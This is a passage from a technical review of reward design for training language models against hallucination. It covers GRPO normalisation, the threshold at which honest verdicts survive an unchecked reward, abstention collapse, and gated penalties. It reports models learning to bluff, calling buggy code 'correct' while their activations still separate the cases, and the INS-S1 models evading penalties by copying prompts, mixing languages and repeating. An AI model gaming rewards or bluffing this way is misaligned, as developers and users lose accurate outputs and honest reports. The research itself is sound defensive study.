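Stating the honest 70% earns a higher average reward than stating 90%, but training favours 90%. After the division, the small gain from higher confidence when the answer is right counts as much as the large loss when it is wrong. The answer is usually right, so more updates favour 90% than 70%. The example is extreme because all eight samples are right or wrong together.

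The simplest fix is to subtract the group's average and skip the division. Another is to normalise each reward separately before adding them, as NVIDIA's GDPO (2026) does. Suppose four answers in a group have no faults and the other four are both false and overconfident. If the program normalises the total, each bad answer gets −1, the same as for a single fault. Normalising the two penalties separately gives −1 for each fault, or −2 in total.

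If each penalty is normalised separately, the developer has to apply the weights afterwards, because dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel them. Rare faults also get a large negative advantage. If the detector flags one answer in eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 before weighting, even if the flag is a mistake.

### An unchecked answer against a checked one

Some training setups reward one kind of answer without checking it. Bottman and Oblomkov studied when models learn to exploit this. In the code experiments described earlier, the verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward, b, of 0.3, and a proven bug earned a reward, r. A model that called a buggy program "correct" therefore always received 0.3.

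Let p be the probability that an honest attempt passes the check. The attempt earns pr on average, while the bluff earns b. In every group that contains both, training favours whichever earns more on average, so honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1

One of the two code models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so r had to exceed about 0.41.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested the rule on school mathematics and on logic puzzles. In the puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. The model earned 0.6 for saying that the goal followed, even without a valid proof, but it earned r for saying that the goal didn't follow only if it gave a complete list of everything that did. Across all the experiments, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the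 cases where bluffing was possible.

### The race just below the threshold

Honest attempts also survived in some runs that started below the threshold, because p can rise during training. Training on each group that contains both kinds of answer makes honest attempts rarer, but the checker rewards only valid attempts, so the remaining ones get better. Honest attempts become more common again if pr/b rises above 1 before they disappear.

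To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control called the lottery. It paid for honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's p. The average reward was the same at the start, but better attempts earned nothing extra. The table shows how often the model gave the honest verdict at the end of training, on puzzles where the goal didn't follow:

| pr/b at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
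|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

In the four checked runs at 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%. Meanwhile, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought pr/b to roughly 1.06. Nearly all of the rise in p came from better attempts rather than from the model attempting only easier puzzles.

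The two checked runs at 0.93 looked alike for 30 steps and then diverged, so a single run this close to the threshold is weak evidence of whether the reward is well chosen. In a mathematical model of the race, the outcome is uncertain between about 0.92 and 0.95 for these puzzles. The model was fitted to runs outside that range. For harder puzzles at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded in advance the model's prediction that each of three checked runs had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering fully, and none did.

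The collapsed models had learned to bluff, although their internal activations still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle. In the ten collapsed models tested, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning still separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

### The early dip and the ceiling

The pr/b rule considers only buggy programs, but the training set also contains correct ones, on which "correct" is the right verdict. Rewarding it there makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step makes the model more honest only when

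p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the push from correct programs relative to the push from buggy ones. κ shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, because a group whose answers all give the same verdict no longer pushes the model towards or away from that verdict.

For both code models, the starting value of 1 + κ corresponded to a pr/b of about 2.1. A run with pr/b between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse before it improves. In a run at 1.25, one model identified 66% of buggy programs before training, none at step 40, 1% at step 60 and 39% at step 100. A developer who stopped at step 60 would have concluded that the reward had failed.

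Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip, and the same model identified 92% of buggy programs after ten steps. But nothing in training then discouraged the model from calling every program buggy, and by step 30 it didn't recognize any correct program as correct.

The influence also runs the other way, since rewarding bug reports makes the model report bugs in correct programs. From measurements on the starting models, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would become the stronger effect above a pr/b of about 2.2. The results fit that prediction:

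| Model and pr/b | Buggy programs identified | Correct programs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2 | 66% | 78% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | 87% | 52% |

Someone who measured only the bugs found would choose a ratio of 3. The dip disappears at nearly the same ratio at which false bug reports begin to dominate, so almost no setting avoids both problems on this task.

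### Paying generously first

If the final reward a developer wants is too strict for the starting model, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest training first with a higher r, then reducing it once the model succeeds often enough to keep pr/b above 1 at the lower value.

On the harder puzzles, the generous phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list. It raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, which raised pr/b under the final reward from 0.92 to 1.07. When training continued from the improved model, three runs ended 78% to 82% honest and never fell below 67%. Three runs that used the final reward from the start ended 20% to 47% honest.

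On the easier puzzles, a model trained at a ratio of 3 stayed at least 89% honest after the ratio was cut to 0.95. When the lottery supplied the generous rewards instead, p didn't rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. So the generous phase seems to need a working checker. Each of these comparisons is a single run.

The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and were trained for at most 200 steps. Many settings had only one run, including every setting on code. Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide by the standard deviation. They calculate that doing so would lower the threshold for one puzzle model from a pr/b of about 1 to 0.77, but they didn't train a model to check.

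### The same contest with "I don't know"

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a mistake, "I don't know" is the guaranteed option. Adding λ to all three rewards puts them in the same form, with a guaranteed reward of b = λ and a reward of r = 1 + λ for a correct answer. The condition pr/b > 1 then becomes p > λ/(1 + λ), where λ/(1 + λ) is the usual break-even probability. But p is now the model's average accuracy on the training questions, and an average below this threshold can make the model stop answering altogether.

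Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which started with 70% accuracy. That puts the critical penalty at 2.34:

| λ | Break-even probability | Problems on which the model abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | About 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% in both runs |

At a penalty of 2.9, the model's accuracy started below break-even, but it kept attempting problems because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. At 9.4, accuracy rose to only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, and the model had stopped attempting problems by step 80. It then abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

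This supports the earlier explanation of why Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model collapsed at λ = 20. The runs also show that a penalty doesn't act on each question separately, because with the two smaller penalties the model still answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was below break-even.

For abstention, a schedule that rewards generously at first would start with a small λ and raise it as accuracy improves. In one run at λ = 0.59, accuracy among attempted problems reached 79% by step 40. By the same formula, a developer could then raise λ to just under 3.8. Bottman and Oblomkov tested their schedule only on the logic puzzles, so using it for abstention remains a suggestion.

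### Sums, gates and weights that depend on success

A schedule changes the penalty over time. A reward formula can also make the penalty depend on how good each answer is.

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, did this for a medical model with 235 billion parameters. They identify two ways in which a model can exploit a plain sum of task reward and hallucination penalty:

- Dilution: the model adds true but unimportant claims. If two of ten claims are false, ten harmless additions cut the hallucination rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything.
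- Conservatism: the model shortens its answers to avoid the penalty, which also limits how much it learns about difficult cases.

A model can dilute its errors by adding true claims. One method counters this by grouping claims that say the same thing and counting each group once. This stops the model from repeating one true claim, but not from adding different ones. The method also weights each claim by its greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer, so that errors in central statements are penalized more. This weighting may have little effect, because even a trivial claim closely resembles the sentence it came from.

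Against conservatism, they reduce the penalty when the answer does badly on the medical task. With T as the task reward and H as the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain, the total is

R = T − λ(T) × H

λ(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(T − 0.85)))

The penalty's weight rises with the task reward, from below 0.01 at a reward of 0.75 to exactly 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. This is meant to let the model learn medical reasoning before it faces the full penalty.

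A gate is stricter, because it withholds a reward completely unless the answer meets a condition. Here is how the three approaches would score the same four answers. The plain sum uses a weight of 1, and the gate pays only if at most 10% of claims lack support:

| Answer | Task reward | Unsupported claims | Plain sum | Gate | Baichuan-M3's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and clean | 0.9 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
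| Strong with errors | 0.9 | 30% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Weak with errors | 0.5 | 30% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weak and clean | 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the gate, a weak answer without errors scores higher than a strong one with errors. If every answer in a group fails the gate, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, whereas Wang and colleagues' sum of grounding and coverage still gives such answers different scores. The weakness of Baichuan-M3's formula is that removing the errors from a weak answer adds no reward, so the penalty has no effect on the questions the model handles worst.

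The formula can also give a better answer a lower total reward. If 20% of an answer's claims are unsupported, raising its task reward from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total from 0.785 to 0.715, because the penalty increases faster than the task reward. This can happen whenever the weighted share of unsupported claims is above 8%. A more gradual penalty curve would avoid it.

Even so, the reported results on the HealthBench medical test are good. The last two columns give the shares of claims that the fact-checker refuted or couldn't settle:

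| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

Dou and colleagues also compared their new method with a fixed penalty, starting from the same intermediate model. Both reduced the hallucination rate to about 3.5%, but the fixed penalty severely reduced the medical score. The new method kept the score at about 0.665, compared with 0.68 for training without a penalty. The two methods differed in both the way they counted claims and the weight, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

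The hallucination test used the same kind of fact-checker as the training reward, but with a stronger model to extract claims and live searches instead of stored results. During training, the program reused stored verdicts for claims with similar wording, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it could treat claims that differed slightly in dose as the same.

A gate can also stop a model from earning one reward at the expense of another. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) multiply a bonus for short reasoning by the accuracy reward in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. A short wrong answer then gets no bonus, so the model can't earn it by giving up early. A method called HARPO gates its writing rewards on predicted hallucination.

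### Penalising one step of a conversation

Dou and colleagues apply penalties to individual exchanges in multi-turn medical interviews. The whole conversation gets a reward, and an exchange with a fault receives only a fraction of it, about 0.1 for a serious fault such as repeating a question and about 0.9 for a minor one such as stiff phrasing.

One approach is to calculate the group's average reward and standard deviation before applying these penalties. In ordinary GRPO, a deduction applied equally to every answer in the group cancels out, so training doesn't correct a fault that appears in all of them. If the average excludes the penalties, such a fault can still lower the advantage of every answer that contains it.

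The effect of a minor penalty grows as the group's rewards become more alike. Suppose a conversation would earn the group's average reward of 0.6, but stiff phrasing lowers its reward to 0.54. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the conversation's advantage is −0.3. If the standard deviation later shrinks to 0.05, the same fault gives an advantage of −1.2. Dou and colleagues regard this as useful because the model corrects serious faults first and style later. But a developer can't tell from the penalty's weight alone how strong its effect will be, because that also depends on how much the rewards vary.

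They also tried a single repetition penalty for the whole conversation. It reduced repeated questions but caused a sharp drop in the logical-flow score that GPT-5 assigned. Penalising only the faulty exchange reduced repetition without that drop. A penalty on the whole conversation also discourages the sound questions in it.

### When one penalty creates the need for another

Zhu and colleagues built INS-S1, a family of insurance models, and added penalties in response to each new fault:

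1. They first penalised content that a detector called HHEM judged the source not to support. The model began copying its prompt word for word.
2. They penalised long runs of words that matched the prompt. The model began mixing Chinese and English, which avoided the matches.
3. They required a single language. The model began repeating the same sentence structures.
4. They penalised repetitive patterns.

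The sequence resembles Pham and colleagues' result, in which a copying penalty stopped the copying but led the model to refuse most questions. The faults in INS-S1 became visible only after the previous penalty had blocked an easier shortcut, so it would have been hard to choose all the weights in advance. Zhu and colleagues give no figures for the separate versions, so it is impossible to tell how severe each fault was or how much harm each penalty did.

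They do compare the 32-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3 model it started from:

| Test | Qwen3-32B | INS-S1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (HHEM) | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Insurance questions | 78.67 | 87.42 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 71.67 | 71.72 |
| Competition programming (Codeforces) | 80.91 | 79.13 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 66.64 | 65.44 |

INS-S1 loses little on unrelated tasks, but its extensive supervised training included general examples meant to preserve its other skills. The table therefore shows the effect of the whole training programme, not of the penalties alone. The hallucination rate is also less impressive than it looks, because HHEM produced both the training reward and the score.

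### Letting the program adjust the weight

A developer can also set a target for the fault and let the program find the weight. Suppose at most 5% of claims may lack support. After each training step, the program updates the penalty:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured rate − target)

λ never falls below 0, and η sets how fast it changes. With η at 2, a measured rate of 9% raises λ by 0.08, and a rate of 3% lowers it by 0.04. This standard technique for optimising under a constraint avoids having to guess how a given weight will affect behaviour.

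However, the measured rate comes from the detector. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of true claims, the measured rate stays near 10% even when every claim is true. The program then keeps raising λ until saying nothing earns a higher reward than making a true claim. Refusing every question also meets the target, because an empty answer contains no unsupported claims. The developer therefore needs a realistic target, an upper limit on λ and a separate requirement for useful content.

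Because of the division in GRPO, raising λ also has no effect in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the program may keep increasing it without changing the training on those questions.

### How to tell that a weight is wrong

The most direct check is to record the average advantage of flagged and unflagged answers during training, since the difference between the two averages shows the penalty after any rescaling. If doubling λ doesn't change that difference, λ isn't controlling the penalty.

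The abstention rate is more informative alongside the accuracy of the answers the model still gives. A sudden rise in abstention may be temporary if that accuracy is approaching λ/(1 + λ) and attempts are still common. In the school mathematics runs at a penalty of 9.4, accuracy stalled at least ten points below this level while attempts disappeared. Lowering λ before attempts disappear gives the model time to improve, because afterwards there are almost none left to reinforce.

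Answers may get shorter because the model leaves out useful content to avoid the penalty, or longer because it adds safe claims to dilute its errors. Measuring both the number and the share of false claims distinguishes this padding from real improvement, because padding lowers only the share.

The developer needs to break accuracy down by difficulty, because an average can hide that a model has given up on hard questions, as happened with the doubled Brier penalty. If the model gives verdicts, the developer also needs separate figures for each kind of case, such as buggy and correct programs.

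Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal damage that the reward doesn't measure, such as the decline in creative writing that Wang and colleagues found after training for grounding alone. The best comparison is with a model trained the same way but with the penalty set to 0. Comparing only with the starting model, as Zhu and colleagues did, doesn't separate harm from the penalty from the effects of the rest of the training. The developer should measure the hallucination rate with a detector that wasn't used in the reward.
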